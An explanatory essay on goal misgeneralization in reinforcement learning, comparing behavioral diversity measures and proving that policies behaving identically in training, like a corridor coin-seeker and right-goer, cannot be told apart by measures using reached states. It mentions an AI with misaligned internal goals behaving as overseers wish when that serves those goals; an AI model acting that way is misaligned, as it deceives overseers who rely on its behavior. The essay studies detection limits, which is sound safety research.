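# Limits of behavioral diversity for telling apart policies with different goals

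## Policies, goals and the search for diverse solutions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, and behavioral diversity is how differently the policies in a set act on the same task. Ordinary training produces one policy, but several search methods collect many that all do the task well. These methods score how different two policies are by comparing what each does in the training environment. Two policies that act identically there get a difference score of zero, even if they pursue different goals elsewhere.

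### A corridor with a coin in it

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) describe the standard setup in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*. An agent can encounter a set of states and choose from a set of actions, and transition rules determine which state follows each action. The states, actions and transition rules make up the environment. A reward function, which assigns a number to each step, is added to the environment. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) deliberately separate the environment from the reward function so that they can study several goals in the same environment.

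In a simple example, an agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from the left, and a coin lies in cell 5. Each action moves the agent one cell left or right. The only reward is 1 for reaching the coin, which ends the episode. The agent sees its own cell and the coin's cell, and this pair is the state. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one episode. In one trajectory, the agent steps right from cell 3, then right from cell 4, and reaches the coin.

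Occupancy condenses such trajectories into a record of how often a policy visits each state, or each pair of state and action. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as a policy's "footprint". The usual version gives later steps less weight, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

m(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

With γ = 0.9, the walk to the coin puts 1 on "right from cell 3", 0.9 on "right from cell 4" and 0 on everything else.

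A policy gives the probability of each action for every input the agent could receive, including inputs it never met in training. The coin could lie in any of the five cells and the agent could stand in any of the other four, which makes 20 inputs. If the coin always lies in cell 5 during training, the agent can encounter at most four of them by trial and error, and the other 16 never occur. Among policies that never randomize, 65,536 step right on all four training inputs. These policies produce the same trajectory and earn the same reward in training, but any two of them differ on at least one of the other 16 inputs. The same problem arises on a much larger scale for a neural network that takes screen images as input, since it assigns action probabilities to any image of the right size, whether or not training produced anything like it.

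Wu, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes*, prove the general statement that a policy's occupancy fixes its action probabilities in the states it visits and leaves them free in the states it never visits. In a visited state s, the probability of action a is m(s, a) divided by the sum of m(s, a′) over all actions a′. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, nonetheless call occupancy a complete characterization of a policy's behavior, under standard assumptions. The two statements agree when the policy has some chance of reaching every state, which it does not have when the coin is fixed in cell 5.

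An agent's choices can be predictable even when training does not determine them. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze, then put them in mazes with two objects, some in colors or shapes absent from training. Training had not rewarded one choice over the other, yet a single score per object predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90 percent of held-out pairs.

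### CoinRun

The standard example of two goals that coincide in training is the video game CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well agents handle new levels. The agent starts at the far left of a level and must pass stationary and moving obstacles to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only source of reward. A level ends when the agent dies, takes the coin or uses up 1,000 steps. A program generates each level from a seed number, so the supply is practically unlimited.

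In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the game to test what the agent had learned to pursue. In every training level, they left the coin at the right end, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. For testing, they moved the coin to a random spot that the agent could reach. An agent pursuing the coin would then stop at it or turn back for it, while an agent that had learned to go right would run on to the wall, which is what their agents mostly did.

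The variety in the training levels did not prevent this because it did not extend to the coin's position. The levels differed in layout and obstacles, so the agents became good at jumping and dodging. Langosco and colleagues point out that a third goal, "go to the tall wall", would also explain much of the same behavior, and they needed further experiments to favor "go right" over it.

### The formal definition

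Goal misgeneralization is the competent pursuit, in new environments, of a goal that matched the intended one only in training. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, write this compactly. Let R be the intended reward, E the training environments and E′ the new ones, and let πᴿ be a policy that maximizes expected reward under R. A policy π misgeneralizes if there is another reward function R′ such that

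on E: π ≈ πᴿ′ ≈ πᴿ

on E′: π ≈ πᴿ′, while πᴿ′ ≉ πᴿ

In CoinRun, R gives a reward of 1 when the agent first collects the coin, and R′ gives a reward of 1 when the agent first reaches the right end of the level. E is the set of levels with the coin at the right end, and E′ is the set with the coin at random positions.

The definition is imprecise. It sets no threshold for "≈", and it refers to a single maximizing policy when there may be many. Without discounting, for example, any policy that gets the coin within 1,000 steps is optimal for R. Abdel Sadek and colleagues avoid the second problem by comparing whole sets of optimal policies. They call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for R′ on that level is also optimal for R. Such a level can never provide a training signal against policies that are optimal for R′, and every CoinRun training level is non-distinguishing.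 A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for R′ is worse than optimal under R by more than a chosen margin. Misgeneralization becomes a risk when almost all training levels are non-distinguishing and most deployment levels are distinguishing.

The third and most awkward gap is that the definition places no limits on R′. Suppose an agent does well in training but gets stuck in a corner in a new level. If R′ is 1 for whatever action the agent takes and 0 for any other, the agent maximizes R′ everywhere. Read literally, the definition therefore counts this failure as pursuit of a goal.

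Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization in a way meant to exclude breakdowns. They model the agent's trajectories in the new environment with two mixtures, one of "agents", which each tend to maximize some reward function, and one of "devices", which each follow a fixed rule with no aim. A policy misgeneralizes if it earns low reward and its trajectories are more probable under the mixture of agents than under the mixture of devices. Whether a policy meets this definition therefore depends on the prior weights over reward functions and devices, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that "low reward" remains undefined. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) add the condition that the agent must still be capable of the intended task in the new setting. When they flip one agent's view upside down, it gets stuck near the top of the map,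 which they class as a capability failure. They class it as goal misgeneralization when the same agent keeps following a partner through a series of targets in the wrong order, collecting penalties all the way.

### Two senses of "goal"

All of these definitions are based on behavior. They define a policy's goal as the reward function that the policy acts as if it maximizes across a stated set of environments. The choice of environments affects which goals fit. For example, the CoinRun agent fits "get the coin" and "go right" equally well on levels with the coin at the right end, but only "go right" when the coin is elsewhere.

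Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish this behavioral objective from an objective that a system uses internally to choose among possible outputs. The behavioral objective is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from behavior, would recover. Even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective in this thin sense, because it keeps water in the bottle, although its designers, not the cap, searched for a way to do that.

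Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say a policy has an internally represented goal if it regularly chooses what to do by forecasting which actions would bring about outcomes it favors. Their clearest example is PlaNet, an agent that generates candidate sequences of actions, uses a learned model to predict where each would lead, and scores the predicted results with a learned model of reward. Represented goals are harder to find in networks without such separate parts, though it is sometimes possible. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) reports that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer, about halfway through a network, track the location of a piece of cheese. Overwriting their activations with values from a maze where the cheese is elsewhere changes where the agent goes.

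A system can have a goal in one sense but not the other. Shah and colleagues explicitly don't require an internal representation, so a bundle of reflexes that reliably ends at the right-hand wall has the goal "go right" in their sense. Conversely, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with misaligned internal goals could behave just as its overseers wish whenever that serves those goals. Behavior is still evidence about internal goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes the classic test from animal psychology, in which experimenters move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. They conclude that the rat has a representation of the goal if it soon stops running to the old spot, and that it has a habit if it keeps running there.

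Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, object that both senses leave open how finely to divide goals. A mouse in a maze might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only to stop being hungry. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. For listing goals, a weaker conclusion seems enough. The list depends on which environments and distinctions someone has specified beforehand, but once those are specified, it is a factual matter whether the mouse runs after a second piece of cheese when the first is gone.

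### Archives of diverse solutions

Quality-diversity search is the best-known way to get a collection of policies from one task. In MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) presented in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, the user picks a performance measure and a behavior descriptor, which is a short list of features of an episode. *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (2023) gives two typical descriptors, the agent's final position and the share of time that a robot's feet touch the ground. The algorithm divides the range of descriptor values into cells and keeps an archive of the best policy found so far in each cell. In *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity*, Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026) describe a loop of four steps. The algorithm selects parents from the archive, varies them, runs each offspring to record its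 performance and descriptor, and inserts it if its cell is empty or holds a worse policy. Their runs use 200,000 such evaluations to fill a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Among related methods, novelty search ignores performance and selects only for behavior unlike what it has already found, while others train a fixed number of policies to be as distinguishable as possible.

Engineers want such archives because a single policy is best only under fixed assumptions. A robot with a damaged leg, for example, can look up a gait that spares the leg. Archives could also help developers who worry about which goal a policy has learned. Shah and colleagues observe that two settings of a network's parameters can both do well in training but differ in new situations, and that which one training finds depends on the learning system's built-in biases and on chance, such as the random initial weights. A single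 training run shows the developer only one outcome. An archive that held both the coin-seeker and the right-goer would show that the training levels don't distinguish the two goals, while there was still time to add levels that do or to ask a person which policy is right. Armstrong and colleagues tried something close to this on CoinRun, with two candidate reward functions.

Whether an archive keeps both the coin-seeker and the right-goer depends on how it sorts policies. Both finish in cell 5 of the corridor with a reward of 1, so they share an archive cell if the descriptor is the final position. MAP-Elites replaces an occupant only when the newcomer scores strictly higher, so it keeps whichever arrives first and discards the other. If the descriptor also counts steps to the left, the archive gains policies that step back once, twice or three times before fetching the same coin. Mouret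 and Clune note that many solutions can map to one cell, and that the archive's members are diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space". To sort policies by goal, a search would have to compare something that puts the coin-seeker and the right-goer in different cells and all the slow routes to the coin in the same cell.

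## What diversity measures record about a policy

In the corridor, the coin-seeker always steps toward the coin and the right-goer always steps right. They behave identically in training, which makes them a good test pair for any diversity measure. Whether a search can tell them apart depends on what its measure takes as input, which may be a few features of an episode, a whole trajectory, an occupancy, or a policy's action probabilities in particular states.

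### Features that someone chooses

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014), the behavior descriptor for a six-legged robot consists of six numbers, the share of time that each leg touches the ground. An archive of gaits organized by these numbers gave the robot a useful starting point for recovering from damage. The paper also describes other descriptors, such as the energy used by each leg or how far the body strays from a straight line. A descriptor records only the features it lists, so under the first one, two gaits with the same pattern of ground contact compete for the same cell in the archive even if one uses far more energy.

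Feiden and Garcke (2025), in *Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Through the Occupancy Measure*, report that the usual descriptor for mazes is the agent's last position. They warn that a search may find no solution if its descriptor does not reflect the obstacles that matter in the environment. The person choosing the descriptor therefore needs to know something about the solution beforehand. Knowing which goals are in question is not enough. For example, someone who suspects that a policy ignores the coin could use the final distance to the coin as a descriptor, but with the coin in cell 5, that distance is 0 for both the coin-seeker and the right-goer.

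### Trajectories and occupancies

Other measures avoid the choice of features by comparing everything that happens in an episode. Masood and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Diversity-Inducing Policy Gradient*, wanted to offer doctors a choice of treatments that work about equally well, such as several small doses of a drug or a single large one. They compare the trajectories of two policies with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between probability distributions:

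MMD²(p, q) = E[k(x, x′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are two independent trajectories from the first policy, y and y′ are two from the second, and k is a similarity score that equals 1 for identical trajectories. The distance is large when each policy's trajectories resemble one another more than they resemble the other policy's. The coin-seeker and the right-goer always produce the same trajectory as each other, so every similarity score is 1 and the formula gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0.

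To compute k for two trajectories, Masood and Doshi-Velez stack the states and actions of each into one long vector and cut both vectors to the length of the shorter episode, so anything after that point doesn't affect k. Their search trains one policy at a time and rewards it for its distance from the most similar earlier policy. In a flat world with four goal locations, any of which solves the task, the search produced policies that headed for different locations. The measure could detect these differences because the policies ended up in different places during training.

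Occupancy-based measures record how often each state and action occurs, but not the order of events. Feiden and Garcke divide the space of states and actions into bins, run a policy once, and use the share of steps in each bin as the policy's descriptor. In the corridor, an agent might wander through cells 3, 2, 3, 4, 3, 4, 5 in one episode and 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5 in another. Without discounting, the two episodes have the same counts for every pair of cell and action. For a policy without memory, losing the order is harmless if there are enough episodes to average over, because the action probabilities that can be computed from the occupancy also determine how likely each trajectory is.

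Hedayatian and Nikolaidis apply the maximum mean discrepancy to occupancies, which removes the need for bins. Their method, AutoQD, passes each state-action pair through a large set of random cosine functions φ and averages the results over n episodes:

ψ(π) = (1/n) Σⱼ (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜʲ, aₜʲ)

The straight-line distance between two such vectors approximates the discrepancy between the two occupancies, with an error that provably shrinks as the number of episodes and of cosine functions grows. The exact discrepancy is zero only when the occupancies are identical. But an archive can't have hundreds of dimensions, so AutoQD projects the vectors onto the few directions in which the better policies vary most, which loses information. On a two-legged walking robot, the projection seemed to put too much weight on the feet, and the search missed gaits in which the robot lifts its legs fully.

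Successor features are a coarser summary of the same kind. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Nearly Optimal Policies with Successor Features*, start from a vector of observable features φ(s, a) and record its average over the states that a policy visits in the long run:

ψ(π) = E[φ(s, π(s))], with s drawn from the policy's long-run state distribution

Some diversity methods look for policies with dissimilar average features, while requiring each policy to earn at least a set fraction of the best possible reward, such as 0.9. Two policies can spend their time in different states and still have the same average features. If the only feature is position, an agent that stays in cell 3 has the same average as one that splits its time evenly between cells 2 and 4.

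None of these measures depends on what a policy would do in a state it never enters. Feiden and Garcke explicitly accept this limit because they are interested in observable differences. That is reasonable if the aim is for a robot to find its way out of a maze, but it excludes all 16 corridor inputs on which the coin-seeker and the right-goer could differ.

### Guessing which policy produced a state

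*Diversity is All You Need* (2018) introduced DIAYN, a method that trains a set of policies, or "skills", without any task reward. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a state and guesses which skill produced it. Each skill then earns a reward for being easy to recognize:

r(s, z) = log q(z | s) − log p(z)

Here z is the skill's index, q(z | s) is the probability the discriminator assigns to that skill given state s, and p(z) is the probability of choosing it at the start of an episode. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) explains that, with N equally likely skills, the reward is zero if the discriminator can only guess at random and log N if it is always right and certain. The average reward therefore estimates the logarithm of the number of distinct skills.

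Zahavy and colleagues show how this relates to occupancy. If the discriminator is as good as possible, Bayes' rule gives its answer:

p(z | s) = d_z(s) p(z) / Σₖ dₖ(s) p(k)

where d_z(s) is how often skill z visits state s. The reward thus depends only on the state occupancies of the skills. If the coin-seeker and the right-goer are the two skills, both visit the same cells equally often, the best guess is ½ everywhere, and both earn log ½ − log ½ = 0. Now replace the right-goer with a policy that sometimes steps back to cell 2 on its way to the coin. Only this policy ever visits cell 2, so it earns the maximum of log 2 there. The discriminator reward would favor adding a second, slower coin-seeker to the set over adding the right-goer.

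DIAYN's objective deliberately discourages skills that can be told apart only by their actions, because an action that doesn't affect the state is hard for an outside observer to notice. An earlier method, VIC, uses only the first and last states of an episode and so favors skills with different destinations, while DIAYN uses every state along the way and favors different paths. Neither method rewards skills for being farther apart once the discriminator can separate them perfectly, so a small but reliable difference in posture can earn as much reward as walking to the other end of the room. Zahavy and colleagues add that the shape of the objective can lead training to settle on a set of skills that is less diverse than the best available one.

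The vocabulary in this literature can be misleading. For example, *VendiRL* (2025) calls z the "goal-defining variable", but z is only a label that training links to some recognizable behavior. It does not represent a reward function that the policy would keep maximizing in a new environment.

### Comparing action outputs

A policy also has outputs that someone can compare directly. Fu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information*, write the general form of such measures as

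D(π₁, π₂) = E[Δ(π₁(· | s), π₂(· | s))], with s drawn from q

where Δ is a distance between two sets of action probabilities, and q is a distribution over states. The choice of Δ has received a lot of attention, but for the coin-seeker and the right-goer everything depends on q.

*System Neural Diversity* (Bettini, Shankar and Prorok, 2023) introduces a measure of the same name for teams of robots. The measure uses the Wasserstein distance for Δ, which is the least effort needed to turn one probability distribution into the other by moving probability around. Suppose two robots choose their speeds from bell curves of the same width, centered on μ₁ and μ₂. The Wasserstein distance is then |μ₁ − μ₂|. The more common Kullback–Leibler divergence is (μ₁ − μ₂)²/2σ², where σ is the width, and it goes to infinity as the policies become less random. System Neural Diversity averages the Wasserstein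 distance over the observations the robots make during the task, and then over all pairs of robots.

In a test of the diversity measure, four robots had to reach goals at random positions. In one version each robot had its own goal, and in others two, three or all four robots shared one. The robots earned the same reward in every version. The diversity score fell as more robots shared a goal and approached zero when all four did.

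Here a behavioral measure tracked differences in goals that reward did not. It worked because, in this environment, every robot could see all the goals and the goals moved from episode to episode, so robots heading for different goals had to choose different velocities given the same observation. If two of the goals had always shared a location, robots pursuing either one could have behaved identically, and the score between them could have been zero.

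DvD, from *Effective Diversity in Population Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), also compares outputs. It describes each policy by its actions on a finite set of states S. It then scores the whole population by the determinant of a matrix of pairwise similarities, as *Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains. For two policies with similarity k, the determinant is 1 − k². For a population of any size, the determinant is 0 if any two policies act identically on S, however varied the others are. The formula does not require the states in S to come from training.

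### Distances in state space

Fu and colleagues argue that action-based scores often miss what people mean by different behavior. Their main example is a grid of 5 by 5 cells in which an agent must get from the top left corner to the bottom right. Any route that uses only steps right and down is optimal. Two of their policies run along the diagonal, close together, and a third follows the edge of the grid. Most people would say that the two diagonal routes are the similar ones, but the action-based scores don't agree:

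| Measure | Two diagonal routes | A diagonal route and the edge route |
|---|---|---|
| Kullback–Leibler divergence between actions | infinite | infinite |
| Share of visited states in which the actions differ | 1/2 | 1/8 |
| Straight-line distance between lists of actions | √7 ≈ 2.6 | 1 |
| Straight-line distance between lists of positions | 2√2 ≈ 2.8 | 2√6 ≈ 4.9 |
| Earth mover's distance between positions | 5.7 | 11.3 |

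The diagonal routes score high because the two policies often step in different directions, even though this hardly separates them. The edge route scores low because, for the calculation, Fu and colleagues treat the diagonal policy's outputs along the edge as equal to the edge policy's. The diagonal policy never visits the edge, so its outputs there don't affect its route and, as Fu and colleagues note, can be arbitrary. Choosing different outputs would have changed the score without changing either route.

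Occupancy has a different problem in the same grid. Two routes with no cell in common count as completely different, whether they run side by side or along opposite edges. The remedy that Fu and colleagues propose is to build in a distance between states:

D(π₁, π₂) = E[g(d(s, s′))]

The expectation is taken over pairs of states, one from each policy. The function d gives the distance between the two states, and g rescales that distance. The earth mover's distance in the table is of this type and measures how far one policy's positions would have to move to match the other's.

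Researchers studying simulated football point out that a single idle player making random moves far from the ball can give a team a high action-based diversity score without changing its play. When they added actions to their own measure in an 11-player corner-kick scenario, the average number of distinct strategies among four policies fell from 2.7 to 1.0. Measures based only on states can also fail. One common score, which estimates how widely the visited states spread, was higher for a set of policies that kept passing to the same player (0.0397) than for a set with four different passing patterns (0.0378). The researchers eventually judged diversity in football by counting distinct passing routes, which amounts to a hand-chosen descriptor.

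These are good reasons to prefer state distances when the aim is a varied set of strategies, but state distances can miss hidden goals. The coin-seeker and the right-goer pass through the same cells at the same times, so their state distance is zero. They differ only in their outputs for states that neither visits, and Fu and colleagues have good reason to treat those outputs as noise.

### States reached and states supplied

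Whether a diversity measure can detect hidden goals therefore depends mostly on where its states come from. Descriptors, trajectory distances, occupancies, successor features, discriminators and state distances all use only states that the policies reach by acting in the training environment. They all give the coin-seeker and the right-goer a distance of zero, and a short proof extends this result well beyond the corridor. Action-based measures can use these states or others, because a policy can be given any input and its output recorded.

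Many researchers deliberately stay with the states that policies reach. Bettini and colleagues collect observations by running the robots, since policies "might present undefined behavior" on observations they never met in training. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build the restriction into a definition. They want repeated runs of one algorithm to produce policies that act alike, because debugging, reward design and safety checks become unreliable when every run behaves differently. They measure how far an algorithm 𝒜 falls short of this by

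V(𝒜) = E[D(π(· | s), π′(· | s))], with s drawn from μ

where π and π′ come from two independent runs, D is a divergence between their action probabilities, and μ is the average state distribution of the policies that the algorithm produces. They require policies to be close "only on the space said policies will visit", which is enough if the aim is for different runs to look the same in use. One consequence, which they mention, is that two algorithms may face comparison on different sets of states.

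A method built on this basis makes a policy act more randomly wherever two estimates of an action's value disagree. Across 18 control tasks, it cut the divergence between runs by about a factor of 100 and roughly halved the variation in reward. This is useful for anyone who needs repeatable training. But if one run produced the coin-seeker and another the right-goer, V would be zero for that pair. A low score is evidence that two runs will act alike in the training environment, but a developer could easily mistake it for evidence that they learned the same goal.

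The distribution μ mixes the states from all the runs, so the calculation can include a policy's behavior in states that only another policy reaches, as it did for the diagonal policy on the edge of the grid. All these states still come from the training environment, and the coin is in cell 5 in every one of them.

Measures that use supplied states can escape this limit. According to Bettini and colleagues, DvD samples states at random, which can include states on which the policies never trained. They also say that an older robotics measure, Hierarchic Social Entropy, compares actions over all states. Masood and Doshi-Velez had to use supplied data in their hospital study because they could not try out treatments on patients. They compared policies by the probabilities each assigned to recorded courses of treatment. Such records can cover situations that a policy would never bring about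 itself, but only those that doctors encountered.

In the corridor, the coin-seeker and the right-goer choose different actions on 10 of the 20 inputs, those where the coin is to the agent's left. A measure that counts disagreements over all 20 supplied inputs gives a distance of 0.5, while every measure based on reached states gives 0.

However, the measure also gives large distances to pairs of policies that differ in no interesting way. Most of the 65,536 deterministic policies that behave perfectly in training behave haphazardly on the other 16 inputs. Two such policies picked at random disagree on 8 of the 20 inputs on average, a distance of 0.4. A search that maximized this score would mostly collect haphazard policies and would give the right-goer little advantage. Supplying states lets the score reflect a difference in goals, but someone still has to choose the states well and separate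 differences in goals from other differences in behavior. Some methods try to do this with unlabeled data from a new setting, or by comparing features and weights inside the networks.

### The case for diversity in training

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, tested the practical argument for a varied set of policies, that one of them may still work when conditions change. They trained several policies in one unchanging environment and then altered it. Their method, SMERL, adds a discriminator reward like DIAYN's to the task reward, but only for policies that already do the task well:

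r_SMERL = r + α · 1[R(π) ≥ R* − ε] · (log q(z | s) − log p(z))

The term in square brackets switches the bonus on when the policy's total reward R(π) is within ε of the best known total R*. R* was estimated by training an ordinary agent, ε was set to 10 percent of that agent's reward, and the bonus was given a weight α of 10. DIAYN, which has no task reward, solved these tasks only occasionally.

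The experiments used three simulated robots. A "cheetah" had to reach a target, while a walker and a hopper had to move forward at a given speed. Each method trained five policies, except the single-policy methods. At test time, Kumar and colleagues put an obstacle in the way, pushed on a joint for a few steps, or switched off some of the motors. They ran each of the five policies for one episode in the altered environment, then ran the one with the highest reward five more times to get the final score.

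SMERL's chosen policy did as well as or better than ordinary training, with either one policy or five, on all three robots and all three kinds of change. Every method failed on most robots when the changes were large. Individual scores from one training run show that the benefit came from having several policies to choose from. The hopper's best policy in training earned 663.9, but only 191.0 under the strongest push reported. Another policy earned 630.8 in training and 635.2 under the same push. The cheetah's scores are negative, and closer to zero is better. Its worst policy in training (−133.1) did best under a push of 500 units, scoring −283.7, while its best policy in training scored −669.5 under that push.

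Some of the same scores are less favorable. With an obstacle in the cheetah's path, the policy that was best in training was also best at every obstacle height, so having alternatives made no difference. None of the walker's five policies had a gait that could cope with the strongest push. The best of them earned 122.2, compared with 894.2 for the best policy in training. Kumar and colleagues also used one of the obstacle tests to choose α and ε, so that test was not entirely new to the method.

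In theory, such a method should survive a change to the environment if the best policy for the altered environment meets two conditions: it earns within ε of the maximum in the training environment, and it produces the same trajectories in both environments. A new obstacle on one of two good paths is covered, because the other path was already available in training and looks the same afterwards. Moving the coin from cell 5 to cell 1 violates the second condition, because the coin-seeker, which is optimal in both corridors, walks right in one and left in the other. The theory therefore excludes the kind of change that would reveal the difference between the coin-seeker and the right-goer. Even for the changes it covers, the proof assumes that the method learns at least as many policies as there are near-optimal ones, which could be far more than five.

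A later study, *Open-Ended Diverse Solution Discovery with Regulated Behavior Patterns for Cross-Domain Adaptation* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023), allows a better estimate of how much the diversity score itself contributes. The researchers trained ten policies per method on four simulated robots, and did this eight times. They then broke joints, disabled sensors or changed friction and mass, ran each policy for 20 episodes in the altered environment, and reported the best policy's result. Their own method, DiR, rewards a policy for moving its legs in ways that earlier policies would not. They compared it with SMERL, with DvD, and with ten policies trained independently with no diversity reward.

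| Damage | Independent runs | DvD | SMERL | DiR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, broken leg | 2868 | 2678 | 2308 | 3060 |
| Walker, broken foot | 1006 | 1016 | 1010 | 1342 |
| Four-legged "ant", broken ankle | 1119 | 1095 | 1177 | 1365 |
| Four-legged "ant", broken hip | 2222 | 1998 | 2148 | 2534 |

DiR had the highest average in all four cases, though results varied a lot between repetitions. With a broken foot, its average of 1342 had a spread of about 410. The independent runs beat both SMERL and DvD in two of the four cases, and their diversity scores in training were almost the same (71.6 for the ant, against 71.5 and 71.6). A single policy did much worse than any set of ten. A good part of the benefit seems to come from having several policies and trying them all, and chance differences between training runs supply much of the variety.

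The choice of diversity measure can still matter a great deal. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis changed the friction and the robot's mass in a two-legged walking task and recorded how well the best policy from each population performed. Over the whole range of friction, AutoQD's total score was 1430, compared with 496 for SMERL and 30 for an archive with hand-chosen descriptors. The populations differed in size, which complicates the comparison with SMERL, since a larger population is more likely to contain a policy that still works after the change. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the approach to fine-tuning large language models and to agents that learn from screen images, where it matched the task performance of standard training with much more diversity.

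Together, these studies give good evidence that a set of policies that reach one goal in different ways can still contain one that works when a route is blocked, a leg is damaged or the floor is slippery. The goal stays the same, whether that is reaching the target or moving forward. Each study uses reward in the new environment to measure how well the robot meets that goal and to find the policy that works.

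The same procedure, applied to a corridor with the coin in cell 1, would immediately pick the coin-seeker over the right-goer if the set contained both. The set would contain both only by luck, because a diversity score from training gives a search no reason to keep both. Choosing between them would also require running the policies in the new corridor and rewarding them for reaching the coin. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge a related limit, that their method can be only as reliable as the match between the reward and the task people have in mind.

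## Why identical training behavior can hide different goals

Every measure that uses only the states policies reach gives the coin-seeker and the right-goer a distance of zero. A better formula would not help, because the result follows from how a policy and an environment jointly produce trajectories, and it holds for any task.

### The zero-distance argument

Let μ(s₀) be the probability that an episode starts in state s₀, and let T(s′ | s, a) be the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. A policy π then produces the trajectory τ = s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, … with probability

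P(τ) = μ(s₀) · π(a₀ | s₀) · T(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | s₁) · T(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Replacing the policy changes only the π factors in a trajectory's probability. Suppose a second policy has the same action probabilities as the first in every state that the first can reach in training. Both policies start in the same states and act alike there, so they reach each next state equally often. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so each trajectory has the same probability under both policies.

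A trajectory-based measure may use final positions, average features, visit counts or a discriminator's predictions, but it is always some function F(P₁, P₂) of the two policies' trajectory distributions. If both distributions equal P, the score is F(P, P), the same as for a policy compared with an exact copy of itself. For a true distance, that score is zero.

Some diversity scores are not true distances. For example, the average gap between states drawn separately from two policies can be positive even when the policies are identical. But such a score still can't distinguish the right-goer from a second coin-seeker, so maximizing it does not favor either one. Adding the training reward does not help, since the reward also depends only on what happens in the episode. Running more episodes only gives a more accurate estimate of the same distribution.

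### Nearly identical behavior

Trained policies seldom match exactly, so the argument needs an approximate form. The total variation distance between two trajectory distributions is

e = ½ Σ_τ |P₁(τ) − P₂(τ)|

The total variation distance between two policies' trajectory distributions is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no trajectory can come from both policies. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any one event, such as "the agent turns back at least once".

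Suppose someone picks one of the two policies by a fair coin toss, runs it for one episode and shows the trajectory to a discriminator that knows both distributions. The best strategy is to name the policy under which the trajectory is more likely. This is right with probability

½ Σ_τ max(P₁(τ), P₂(τ)) = (1 + e)/2

because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the difference between them. Nielsen (2014), in *Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, proves the same identity in terms of the error rate, (1 − e)/2. If e is 0.01, even a perfect discriminator is right only 50.5 percent of the time.

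The bound also limits other measures. Holden and Lyons (2018), in *Lower bounds for trace reconstruction*, note that applying the same function to data from two distributions cannot increase their total variation distance. A behavior descriptor is such a function, so the best guess of the policy from the descriptor is no more accurate than the best guess from the full trajectory. If a feature ranges from 0 to 1, its averages under the two policies differ by at most e. If the similarity scores lie between 0 and 1, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is at most 2e², which is 0.0002 when e is 0.01.

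Repeated episodes help, but slowly if the difference is rare. Suppose one policy does something in a fraction p of episodes that the other never does. The chance that n independent episodes all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a difference appears in each episode with probability p = 0.01, the chance of missing it is 37 percent after 100 episodes and 5 percent after 300. With p = 0.001, reducing that chance to 5 percent takes about 3,000 episodes. A search that runs each candidate only once would miss a 1 percent difference 99 percent of the time.

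A change in how often both policies do something is even harder to detect. Holden and Lyons find that distinguishing an event that never happens from one that happens with probability δ takes a number of samples proportional to 1/δ. Distinguishing a probability of 50 percent from 50 percent plus δ takes a number proportional to 1/δ². For δ = 0.01, this raises the number of episodes needed from hundreds to tens of thousands.

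Training can also fail to rule out a wrong goal when few training levels distinguish it from the intended one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues scale rewards so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1, and count training as successful if the policy's average reward comes within ε of the best possible. They prove that if no more than a fraction ε of training levels distinguish the two goals, some policy succeeds in training and is still optimal for the wrong goal in deployment. Such a policy loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others, so its average loss stays within ε. Their example is a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. A policy that always runs to that corner fails only in the few mazes where the cheese is somewhere else.

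### The corridor before and after the coin moves

The corridor is small enough to calculate all of this exactly. The agent starts in cell 3, and each episode now lasts at most two steps, enough to reach either end. With the coin in cell 5, both policies have the occupancy worked out earlier, 1 on the first step right and 0.9 on the second, so every difference is zero.

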